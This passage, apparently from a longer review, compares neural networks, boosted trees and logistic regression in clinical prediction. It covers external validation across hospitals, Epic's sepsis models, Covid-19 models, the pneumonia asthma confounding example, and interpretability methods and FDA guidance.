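Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the hospital would act. If t is 5%, the last fraction is 1/19, so the hospital would accept 19 false alarms to find one more patient who is about to die. On this measure, the trees gained at most 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients.

Averages like this can hide a benefit for the patients who most need it. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) reports the figures from the version later published in the *Lancet Digital Health*. The trees gained 0.9 correct identifications per 10,000 among patients with low NEWS scores and 78.1 among those with scores of 7 or more.

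*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference when it compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut. The best was eCART, another set of boosted trees, which predicted death or a move to intensive care with an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.829 for NEWS. At thresholds chosen to find a similar share of the patients who deteriorated, eCART would have raised alarms for 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed 66 more deteriorations. But NEWS, which does not use AI, beat the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available commercial AI score with an AUC of 0.808.

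Neither study can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data, since a model with laboratory results should beat a score based on vital signs. *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* (2026) also included a logistic regression. On patients from outside the training data, boosted trees had an AUC of 0.82, the regression 0.77 and NEWS 0.67. The regression therefore achieved two thirds of the trees' improvement over NEWS. The trees beat the regression by 0.05, a larger margin than any of Burke's networks achieved, but they are not a neural network.

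### Images, signals and text

*Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (2025) describes machine learning as clearly superior for medical images and text, but inconsistent for tables. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, attribute this partly to structure. A network can exploit the order of words and the arrangement of neighbouring pixels, but the columns of a table could go in any order.

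An ECG that records twelve leads for ten seconds, 500 times a second, produces 60,000 numbers. A logistic regression would give each number its own weight, such as one for the voltage in the third lead at 4.2 seconds. This would not work, because the voltage at a given moment means nothing by itself. If the patient's heart beats a tenth of a second later, every peak moves to a different input.

A convolutional network, a type commonly used for images and signals, applies the same small set of weights at every point in the recording. It can therefore detect a shape wherever it occurs, and it needs far fewer weights than if each position had its own. Later layers combine these shapes into larger patterns. The network learns from the outcomes which shapes matter, so nobody has to list them in advance.

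A cardiologist can measure the height of each wave and give the measurements to a regression, which may do very well if the list of measurements is complete. But nobody knows whether it is complete. In the 2026 Swedish study of blocked arteries, the deep network found more than twice as many blockages as the standard ECG criteria, a list that experts wrote. The study didn't compare the network with regression, but the result suggests that the tracings contained useful information missing from the experts' list.

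Baxt and most of the cancer researchers gave their networks tables of findings that a person had already chosen and interpreted, which is the kind of data where neural networks add the least. Neural networks can also be combined with other methods, as in the Danish study, where a network turned written medical histories into numbers and boosted trees made the prediction.

### What would settle the matter for tables

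Another count of published wins would not help much, because it would have the same biases. A better test would compare the methods on many clinical data sets, chosen by a rule written down beforehand, with the same predictors for every method. The regression should include penalties, nonlinear terms and a few interactions that doctors consider plausible. A team with no stake in any method should run the comparison and publish every result, including AUC, calibration and net benefit.

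The team should vary the number of training patients within each data set, say from 200 to 100,000, because small and large studies also differ in their diseases and variables. If the networks' advantage over regression grows with the number of patients, it comes from their flexibility. If the advantage is largest at 200 patients and then shrinks, it comes from pretraining. The team should also add some artificial effects to the data, as Plate's group did, to confirm that each method can find an interaction when there is one.

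The test sets would have to be large. If two models disagree about 15% of patients, as in the earlier example, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point in accuracy requires about:

n = 7.84 × 0.15 / 0.01² = 11,760 test patients

Hardly anyone in the 1990s had that many. The Danish hospitals have records of more than 800,000 people. The range of data sets also matters. When Ebrahim compared the fixed scenarios with the random designs, they agreed in only 12 to 15 of 48 cases, depending on the model. A result from a few convenient data sets could easily reverse on a few others.

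## Did the results hold in other hospitals?

A model that matches or beats regression on one hospital's patients may still do badly on another's. Wyatt and Altman made generality one of their requirements for this reason, but researchers in the 1990s rarely tested it. Those who did mostly found that their models lost a little accuracy in a new hospital. In the worst case, a network that had detected nine in ten heart attacks detected only about half elsewhere.

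### Why a model can fail when it moves

The simplest reason is that the disease may be more or less common in the new place. In *Personalized diagnosis in suspected myocardial infarction* (2023), which tested a heart-attack model on 23,411 patients from around the world, the share of patients with an infarction ranged from 5.5% to 16.8% between groups. Suppose that Baxt and Skora's network, with its sensitivity and specificity of 96%, moves from an emergency department where 7% of patients have an infarction to a walk-in clinic where only 1.4% do. If its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, these are the results for 10,000 patients in each place:

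| | Emergency department | Walk-in clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Infarctions | 700 | 140 |
| Infarctions found | 672 | 134 |
| False alarms | 372 | 394 |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 25% |
| Cleared patients who have an infarction | 1 in 320 | 1 in 1,700 |

The network raises about as many false alarms at the clinic as before, but there are only a fifth as many infarctions to find, so a larger share of its alarms are false. But a patient it clears there is less likely to have an infarction than one it cleared in the earlier setting.

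This problem is easy to correct if the clinic knows how common infarction is among its patients:

new odds = old odds × (local odds of disease / odds of disease in the training data)

Here the fraction is 0.0142 / 0.0753, or 0.19. If the network that gave the 70-year-old with chest pain an 88% probability came from the emergency department, the corrected probability in the clinic would be 58%. For a neural network, the correction means subtracting 1.67 from the constant c in the output formula. It works only if each finding is as common in the clinic as in the emergency department, both among patients with the disease and among those without it.

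The mix of obvious and less obvious cases often differs between hospitals, and then sensitivity can change too. Suppose a network finds 98% of infarctions with an obvious ECG and 70% of the others. In a hospital where 80% of infarctions are obvious, its sensitivity is 92%. If ambulances take most of the obvious cases straight to a specialist centre, as in the Swedish study of blocked arteries, perhaps only 20% of the remaining infarctions are obvious. Sensitivity then falls to 76%, although the network detects each kind as well as before.

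A model can also be less accurate at another hospital because doctors there record symptoms differently. Suppose doctors at the training hospital tick "sweating" for 40% of patients with infarctions and 10% of the others, so that a tick multiplies the odds of an infarction by four. Doctors elsewhere may tick it for 60% of patients with infarctions and 40% of the others. A tick there should multiply the odds by only 1.5, but the model will still give it the weight it had at the training hospital.

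Hospitals may also define the disease differently, or use different rules to decide when it began. Finally, some inputs reflect what doctors do rather than how ill the patient is. A model can learn that patients on antibiotics often have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but doctors prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. The model then partly predicts the doctors' suspicions, and may fail where doctors prescribe differently.

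### Edinburgh, Sheffield and a network that lost its sensitivity

The Sheffield and Edinburgh group preparing a hospital trial in 1992 did some of the most careful early work on this problem. In *A Comparison of Logistic Regression and Artificial Neural Network Models*, Kennedy, Harrison and Marshall (1994) used 39 clinical and ECG findings from 1,470 patients with chest pain in the two cities. They built a network and a logistic regression from some of the Edinburgh patients, then tested the network on data from both cities and compared it with the regression and with the emergency doctors.

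A later paper from the group contains the clearest case of sensitivity falling. Kennedy and colleagues (1997), in *An Artificial Neural-Network System for Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial-Infarction*, turned 39 findings into 53 yes-or-no inputs and tested a network on 200 patients, then on 91 from a different centre:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, first test (200 patients) | 91.2% | 90.2% | 84.9% |
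| Network, different centre (91 patients) | 52.4% | 80.0% | 44.0% |
| Admitting doctors, different centre | 28.5% | 76.9% | 28.6% |

The figures in the second row are consistent with the network finding 11 of 21 infarctions. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 30% to 74%, but even the upper end is well below 91%. A badly chosen threshold cannot fully explain the worse results, because lowering the threshold to find more infarctions would have reduced specificity even further.

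The doctors at the second centre did even worse, finding only 6 of the 21 infarctions. These infarctions were probably hard for anybody to recognise, so the mix of patients may explain much of the fall. A model can also do much worse at a new hospital and still outperform the doctors who would use it.

The group's larger tests went much better. Harrison and Kennedy (2005), in *Artificial neural network models for prediction of cute coronary syndromes*, widened the target to acute coronary syndrome, which includes infarctions and episodes where the heart is dangerously short of blood but no muscle has died. They trained a network with 13 inputs at one hospital and tested it at two others. Harrison and Kennedy (2008), in *Automatic Covariate Selection in Logistic Models for Chest Pain Diagnosis*, used the same three hospitals and a small sample from a fourth for a logistic regression:

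| Hospital | Patients | Network AUC | Regression AUC | Regression sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Infirmary, Edinburgh (training) | 1,253 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 94% / 93% |
| Western General, Edinburgh | 1,268 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 87% / 86% |
| Northern General, Sheffield | 626 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% / 90% |
| Leicester Royal Infirmary | 152 | – | 0.97 | 92% / 92% |

Both models did worst at the other Edinburgh hospital, the Western General. It had a regional cardiac unit, and many of the city's less urgent chest-pain patients went to clinics instead. Chest pain accounted for 10.1% of its emergency patients, compared with 4.2% at the Royal Infirmary. A hospital a few miles away can therefore be a harder test than one in another part of the country.

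Some of the apparent loss was due to overfitting, since the figures in the first row come from the training patients. But when Harrison and Kennedy cross-validated the regression at the Royal Infirmary, its AUC was still 0.971. Overfitting therefore explains only about a fifth of the drop to 0.93, and the rest came from the change of hospital.

The researchers had already used Bayes' rule to adjust the regression's probabilities to each hospital's disease frequency, but the threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity was still 0.23 at the Royal Infirmary, 0.34 in Sheffield and 0.42 in Leicester. A hospital that copied the original threshold would have got a different balance of missed cases and false alarms.

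Kennedy and Harrison (2006), in *Identification of patients with evolving coronary syndromes by using statistical models*, investigated the cause of such losses using another regression model, with 25 inputs. On its training patients, the model correctly classified 98.2% of infarctions with the classic ECG change and 96.2% of those without it. At three other hospitals, these figures fell to 97.3% and 91.9%. The miss rate more than doubled for the less obvious infarctions, where doctors most need help. A different mix of the two kinds could not by itself have pushed overall sensitivity below 96.2%. Kennedy and Harrison traced the decline to clinical findings that had different diagnostic weight in different hospitals.

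These tests were probably easier than everyday use would have been, because doctors at all the hospitals filled in a form designed for the research, and the researchers settled the final diagnoses by the same method everywhere. A model that takes its inputs from routine records does not get such consistent data.

### Simpler models and a cancer network

Simple models held up well. In *Early Diagnosis Of Acute Myocardial Infarction Using Clinical And Electrocardiographic Data*, Kennedy, Burton and colleagues (1996) built regressions from 600 Edinburgh patients. Adding inputs kept improving the fit to the training data, but a regression with only six inputs did best on new patients. Its accuracy was 84.3% in Edinburgh and 83.6% in Sheffield. Regressions published by other groups did worse on the same patients.

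Tsien, Fraser and colleagues (1998), in *Using Classification Tree and Logistic Regression Methods to Diagnose Myocardial Infarction*, found a larger drop in performance with their own models. Infarctions made up 21% of the Edinburgh test patients and 31% of those in Sheffield. A decision tree and a regression built on Edinburgh data both had an AUC of 0.94 in Edinburgh, but only 0.90 and 0.89 in Sheffield. An American decision tree from 1982 scored 0.84 in both cities. So the Edinburgh models did better where they were built, but they still outperformed the American tree in Sheffield. Tsien and colleagues noted that no such diagnostic aid had come into general use, and that one reason people gave was the difficulty of transferring results to other hospitals.

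Bottaci and colleagues trained six neural networks on data from 334 colorectal cancer patients at one institution to predict death within periods from 9 to 24 months (*Artificial Neural Networks Applied to Outcome Prediction for Colorectal-Cancer Patients*, 1997). The networks averaged 60% sensitivity and 88% specificity. The team then applied the 12-month network, without retraining, to patients from an institution in another region. It was right in 90% of cases (95% interval 84% to 96%), while two consultant surgeons with the same data were right in 79% and 75%.

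The design was good because the team froze the network and concealed the outcomes. But the width of the interval implies that the study had only about 100 patients. If 15% of them died within the year, predicting survival for every patient would also have beaten both surgeons. The result suggests that the network's performance carried over to the new hospital, but not that it could identify the patients who would die.

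Harrison and Kennedy wrote in 2005 that earlier studies had not addressed calibration or performance at other centres. This was a slight overstatement, given Bottaci's work and their own, but such tests remained unusual for years, including in the machine-learning studies of cancer prognosis described earlier.

### Covid-19

The covid-19 pandemic produced the largest burst of medical prediction models so far. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) found 66 models in papers available by 7 April 2020. Forty-seven were for diagnosis, including 34 that used medical images. Some had an AUC above 0.99. The reviewers used the PROBAST checklist to rate every model at high or unclear risk of bias, and they recommended none for use. Common faults included unrepresentative comparison patients, overfitting, and leaving out people still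 in hospital when the study ended.

In one imaging study, a model achieved a nearly perfect AUC of 0.996 on a test that used infected patients from China and uninfected people from the United States. Any difference between the scanners or imaging settings in the two countries could have helped the model separate the groups. It couldn't rely on such differences in a hospital where everyone goes through the same scanner with the same settings.

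Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, kept the 62 of adequate quality, and judged none of the models in those 62 to be of potential clinical use. A later update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* covered 731 models. It focused on the 606 that predicted who would fall ill or how patients would fare, and rated 29 of them, or about 5%, at low risk of bias.

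A high risk of bias means that nobody can trust a model's published accuracy, but it does not prove that the model fails. Some of the rejected models may have been adequate, and hospitals could not tell which ones.

Researchers later tested models on patients from many places. For *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* (2024), a team set out to test models for hospital patients in low- and middle-income countries, but could test only four of the 144 eligible models. It rejected 35 for bias in their patients or predictors, and 11 because their developers had not published or supplied the full formula. The other 94 needed inputs, such as scans or blood values, that were missing from the data, so the hospitals could not have run them.

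A few did better. *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation* examined 49 Covid-19 scores in depth and found five with a low risk of bias. It recommended only the 4C Mortality Score, because of the number and variety of studies that had validated it.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Most of the Covid-19 models were published but not used in hospitals. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic records, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals used. It was a penalised logistic regression, so its later problems cannot be blamed on neural networks. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

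*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. It found 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

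Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had asked a less useful question.

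Epic replied, in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, that the test ignored the tuning required before use and that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of cases and left the AUC at 0.63. Tuning the weights might have helped more.

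In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. They set the threshold in each system to find 60% of sepsis cases:

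| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one in all four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across them under a single definition of sepsis, so its performance depended on the hospital as well as the definition. The new version's performance still varied, partly because sepsis that starts in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis that patients arrive with. In Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory.

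The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded Michigan patients who developed sepsis before then. Counting them as missed reduces the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how much sepsis the software can find.

The results also depend on whether patients or individual predictions are counted. Hospitals usually judge such a model by each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but it produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted patients and 0.62 when they counted every prediction, and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5%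 to 4%. Figures per patient are also hard to compare between hospitals, because a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score, and the typical patient had 93 scores in Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth.

### Better models or local testing

In an editorial on the Michigan study, doctors from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente called for external validation before hospitals widely adopt a commercial model. They expected many hospitals to find complex models too hard to test, so developers would have to publish how and where a model had worked, or share the code and data. The six-input regression from Edinburgh supports this view, because it performed almost as well in other hospitals as it did where it was developed.

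The opposing view is that hospitals differ too much for any one model, so each must test and adjust its own. Epic's reply assumed this. The same editorial also called for health systems to employ data scientists to do this, just as they have clinicians adapt national guidelines to local patients. Wong and colleagues recommend testing a model locally before use, but note that hospitals commonly adopt these tools without doing so.

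Adjusting a model need not mean retraining it. A hospital can keep all the weights and estimate just two numbers:

local log-odds = a + b × (the model's log-odds)

The number a corrects for a difference in disease frequency, and b corrects predictions that are too extreme. In Wynants's review, one Covid-19 model had a slope b of 0.56 on outside patients. If a is zero, its prediction of 90% should have been 77%, and 10% should have been 23%. A few hundred patients may be enough to estimate both numbers. But when b is positive, the correction leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it could not have fixed the first Epic model's poor ranking of patients in Michigan.

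Retraining all of a model's weights can improve how it ranks patients by risk, but small hospitals have too few cases to do this. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year, 3.3% of them involving sepsis, sees 165 sepsis cases a year. That is enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within about 7 percentage points. But under the rule of ten events per variable, fitting a regression with 30 inputs would take 300 cases, or nearly two years' worth, and the hospital's patients and practices may change in that time.

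Monitoring a model after launch is difficult because alerts change what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt doctors to do both, so that a doubtful case was recorded as sepsis and the model looked more accurate. They found no significant change in how often the hospitals recorded sepsis, which is reassuring, but they know of no standard solution to this problem.

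The evidence supports giving developers and hospitals different jobs. The chest-pain models ranked patients nearly as well in new hospitals but needed new thresholds, which a hospital can set for itself. Only the developer can remove inputs such as antibiotic orders from every customer's model and report results for several hospitals separately instead of as one average. Progress on both jobs has been uneven. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used Epic's second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

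It is also unclear how much the local adjustment helps, because all four health systems in the 2026 study had adjusted the new model before anyone tested it. They could measure the effect by running an unadjusted copy silently in the background, as they did with Epic's old model.

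## Does it matter that doctors cannot see the reasoning?

Testing a model in other hospitals can expose a pattern that holds only where the model was built, but not a misleading pattern that holds everywhere. In the best-known example, researchers from Pittsburgh and elsewhere tried in the 1990s to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, later recalled that neural networks were the most accurate models. But the team decided not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what they had learned.

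### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About one in nine of these patients died, but many of the others could probably have taken antibiotics at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable. The researchers wanted a model that could pick out these low-risk patients. The models they compared included a neural network, a logistic regression and a set of if-then rules that a program had learned from the data.

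*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One of its rules classified patients under 23 with blood oxygen above 47.5 as low risk. Any doctor can read such a rule and object to it.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The paper attributes the lower death rate to hospitals usually sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would send home patients whose survival depended on intensive care.

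Neither of the 1990s papers mentions the asthma rule, and the famous account of it dates from about twenty years later. However, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new model to the same 14,199 patients and found the pattern again. The explanation is less certain than the pattern, because they give no figures for how many patients with asthma went to intensive care. The data also covered only people admitted to hospital, so if doctors admitted people with asthma even when their pneumonia was mild, the asthma patients in the data would have been less ill on average. In both explanations, the lower death rate comes from the doctors' caution and not from asthma.

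### How treatment creates the pattern

These invented figures show how it can happen. For simplicity, suppose that, apart from asthma, the patients in intensive care are no sicker than those on the ordinary ward.

| | Patients | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma, ordinary ward | 9,000 | 1,080 | 12% |
| No asthma, intensive care | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| No asthma, all | 10,000 | 1,120 | 11.2% |
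| Asthma, ordinary ward | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 54 | 6% |
| Asthma, all | 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% |

Asthma makes patients 50% more likely to die, whether or not they get intensive care. But 90% of the patients with asthma got intensive care, compared with 10% of the others, so the patients with asthma died less often overall.

A model that helps to decide where to treat a patient cannot use the place of treatment as an input, because nobody has chosen it yet. It can learn only from the two rows marked "all". A logistic regression with asthma as its only input would give it this coefficient:

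ln(72 / 928) − ln(1,120 / 8,880) = −0.49

If everyone had stayed on the ordinary ward, the coefficient would have been +0.48, so the model has the size of the effect about right but the direction wrong.

None of the checks described so far would reveal this error. The test patients with asthma also went to intensive care, so the wrong sign makes the model's predictions more accurate. More training data would only make the estimate of −0.49 more precise, and data from a second hospital that treats asthma the same way would confirm it.

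In a regression, anyone can see from the minus sign next to "asthma" that it lowers the predicted risk. The network in the 1997 study had 63 inputs, eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Asthma had a separate weight for each hidden unit, and each unit combined it with the 62 other inputs, so no single weight showed whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk.

Caruana and colleagues write that the team assumed the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by removing the asthma input or retraining without those patients, but they worried that the network had also learned similar patterns nobody had thought of. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get more intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by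 changing one coefficient.

### Two accounts of the network's accuracy

Caruana's account suggests that the team gave up a lot of accuracy for safety. On one set of patients, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the other its AUC was about 0.02 higher. Yet the 1997 paper reports that all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

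The two accounts do not measure the same thing. The large gap matches a later study from the same project, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*:

| | 1997 study | 2005 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199, all in hospital | 2,287, in hospital or at home |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death, a severe complication or certain admissions to intensive care |
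| Measure | Deaths among patients predicted to survive | AUC |
| Result | All eight models within one percentage point | Network 0.863, regression 0.774 |

The measure used in 1997 suits the decision better than the AUC. A hospital wants to know how many of the people it sends home will die, and the AUC also depends on how well a model ranks patients who are obviously too ill to go home. But models "within one percentage point" of each other can still differ substantially when the error rates are that small. Cooper and colleagues repeated the analysis on different random splits of the data and let each model choose the safest 30% of patients, about 1,306 each time. On average, 0.9% of the network's choices died, or about 12 patients, compared with 1.5%, or about 20, for a method that predicts from the most similar past patients.

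The study found no reliable difference between the network and logistic regression. The regression had a slight unfair advantage because its developers had used all the patients, including the test patients, to pick candidate variables. The team estimated that detecting a difference in performance between the regression and the other models would take 27,000 to 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and the threshold.

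The gap of 0.09 in the 2005 study is misleading for another reason. The same regression method scored 0.829 with only 800 training patients but 0.774 with all 1,601, when it used 102 variables. If the outcome was as common among the training patients as among the test patients, about 184 of them had it. That is fewer than two per variable, far below the rule of ten. Cooper and colleagues suspected that the way the method selected variables was at fault.

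Other readable models did much better. The rule learner reached 0.851 with 35 rules, and one version of the simple Bayesian method that de Dombal had used in Leeds reached 0.854. Neither was significantly worse than the best network, which averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. So on these data, choosing one of these readable models would have lowered AUC by about 0.01, not 0.09. This makes the decision against the network look easier than Caruana remembers.

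Neither paper reports that decision. The 1997 paper calls the network's "black-box nature" a weakness because the network is hard to inspect or to correct with medical knowledge. The 2005 paper is more favorable and estimates that American emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year by following the network's advice, a figure it calls preliminary. The estimate assumes that patients the network would send home would do as well there as they did under the care they received. Of the 394 such patients in the test set, 132 had been treated in hospital.

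That assumption fails for asthma. All three of the project's papers state some version of it, and Ambrosino's puts it in italics. A careful reader could have seen the general danger from the description of the data, without looking inside any model, but the readable rules exposed a specific error that somebody could fix.

### A model that experts can edit

By 2015 Caruana wanted a model as accurate as a network but as easy to correct as a regression. The solution was a generalised additive model with some interactions added:

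log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₄₆(last finding) + terms for a few pairs of findings

Each f is a curve that the program learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. The program first fits a curve for each of the 46 findings. It then searches the 1,035 possible pairs for interactions that the curves do not capture, and here it kept ten. In one of these, between age and cancer, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients.

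A doctor can look at each curve on a graph and each pair on a coloured map. Since the model only adds the terms up, changing one does not change the others. The coefficients from the invented table show the effect for a patient with asthma whose other findings imply a risk of 12%. The learned term of −0.49 lowers the prediction to 7.7%. If an expert deletes the term, the prediction is 12%, and if the expert replaces it with +0.48, the prediction is 18%.

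The additive model's AUC was 0.858 on the 1997 data, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. Caruana and colleagues did not rerun the earlier neural network, but if it was about 0.02 ahead of regression, as they say, the additive model roughly matched it.

The graphs also revealed problems the team had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91% of patients had a zero.

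### How readable models can mislead

To edit a term, an expert needs to know what value should replace it. Hardly any patients with asthma in the pneumonia data had gone without intensive care, so the data could show that −0.49 was wrong for a patient at home, but not that +0.48 was right. The expert has to guess the new value, and no test on existing records can check that guess.

Deleting the asthma input and retraining may not remove the pattern either. People with asthma often wheeze, and wheezing was another of the 46 findings, so a retrained model could learn that wheezing lowers the risk. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs changes the curves for related ones, and that nobody should read the curves as causal. But it is easy to read a graph of risk against age that way. In their graph, risk jumped at about age 67 and again at 86, and they could not tell whether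 the cause was retirement, the way doctors treat the very old, or overfitting.

The same paper also describes a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. That is too many graphs for anyone to study, so the researchers showed only the six terms that added most to each patient's predicted risk. A harmful term that lowers the predicted risk would never appear on such a list.

### Examining a network from outside

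A doctor who cannot read a network's weights can still change one input and see how the prediction changes. Baxt measured the influence of each input on the heart-attack network in 1992. Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects in a Network*, then estimated how uncertain those measurements were. Bootstrapping means redoing the calculation on many random draws of patients from the original group, with repeats allowed within each draw. If an input's effect varies widely from draw to draw, it may depend on a handful of patients.

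The pneumonia team could have done the same for asthma. They could have checked all 63 inputs in an afternoon. Combinations are harder to check, since 63 inputs make 1,953 pairs and 39,711 groups of three.

Findings can interact, as they did in the invented case of a 70-year-old with chest pain. The network gave a probability of 12% with neither sweating nor an ECG change, 18% with sweating alone, 26% with the ECG change alone and 88% with both. Starting from 88%, removing sweating lowers the probability by 62 percentage points, and removing the ECG change lowers it by 70. Those reductions add up to 132 points, but removing both findings lowers the probability by only 76.

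Shapley values, a popular way of explaining predictions, solve this by averaging over the orders in which the findings could be added. Sweating adds 6 points if it comes first and 62 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 34. The ECG change gets 42, which brings the sum to the correct total of 76. But sweating never changes this patient's probability by 34 points, so a doctor who read that number as the effect of sweating would be wrong about patients both with and without the ECG change.

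Some explanations reflect the network even less. Many programs for medical images show a heat map of the areas that supposedly influenced the prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones. Some of the methods they tested still produced nearly the same maps, so those maps mostly reflected the image rather than what the network had learned.

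Even a faithful explanation needs interpreting. Baxt suggested in 1994 that the heart-attack network might be accurate because of the relationships that contradicted medical teaching, but the asthma rule contradicted medical teaching too. Measuring an input's effect does not show whether the network has made a medical discovery or picked up the effect of treatment.

Baxt's network was probably safer in this respect. It diagnosed heart attacks, and whether a patient is having one is mostly settled before treatment, whereas a pneumonia patient's survival depends heavily on the treatment they receive. Hidden reasoning is therefore more dangerous in a model that predicts outcomes than in one that diagnoses a disease already present.

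### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. They still use drugs whose mechanism is uncertain, because trials show that patients benefit. Defenders of neural networks argue that an opaque model should be judged the same way. This is a strong reply to anyone who demands understanding for its own sake, and it fits Wyatt and Altman's view that a model, like a drug, should be tested in a trial.

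But a trial measures average outcomes, and the asthma rule would harm a minority. Suppose a model sends patients with asthma home, where 18% die, instead of to hospital, where 7.2% do. By the formula used earlier for chest pain, a trial would need about 144 patients with asthma in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in deaths. If one pneumonia patient in eleven has asthma, as in the table, the trial would need about 3,200 patients in total. The researchers would also have to examine the asthma patients separately, which they would have little reason to do unless they already suspected a problem. The overall result might still look good if the model helped enough of the other patients.

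A model's effect is also less stable than a drug's. Aspirin works the same way whatever other doctors do, but the asthma pattern exists only while doctors send patients with asthma to intensive care. The pattern would disappear if they followed the model's advice.

Testing a model in a trial and inspecting its reasoning reveal different faults. We would want both for a model used to decide which patients go home, but a trial alone might be enough for one whose errors do little harm.

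### What the law requires

Wyatt and Altman's "learned intermediary", a doctor who understands the model, has a rough counterpart in current American regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some decision support software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis of its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

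The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which patients' data it was built on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected inputs for each patient. The guidance lists machine learning among the acceptable methods, so it does not rule out neural networks, and it does not call for developers to disclose the weights.

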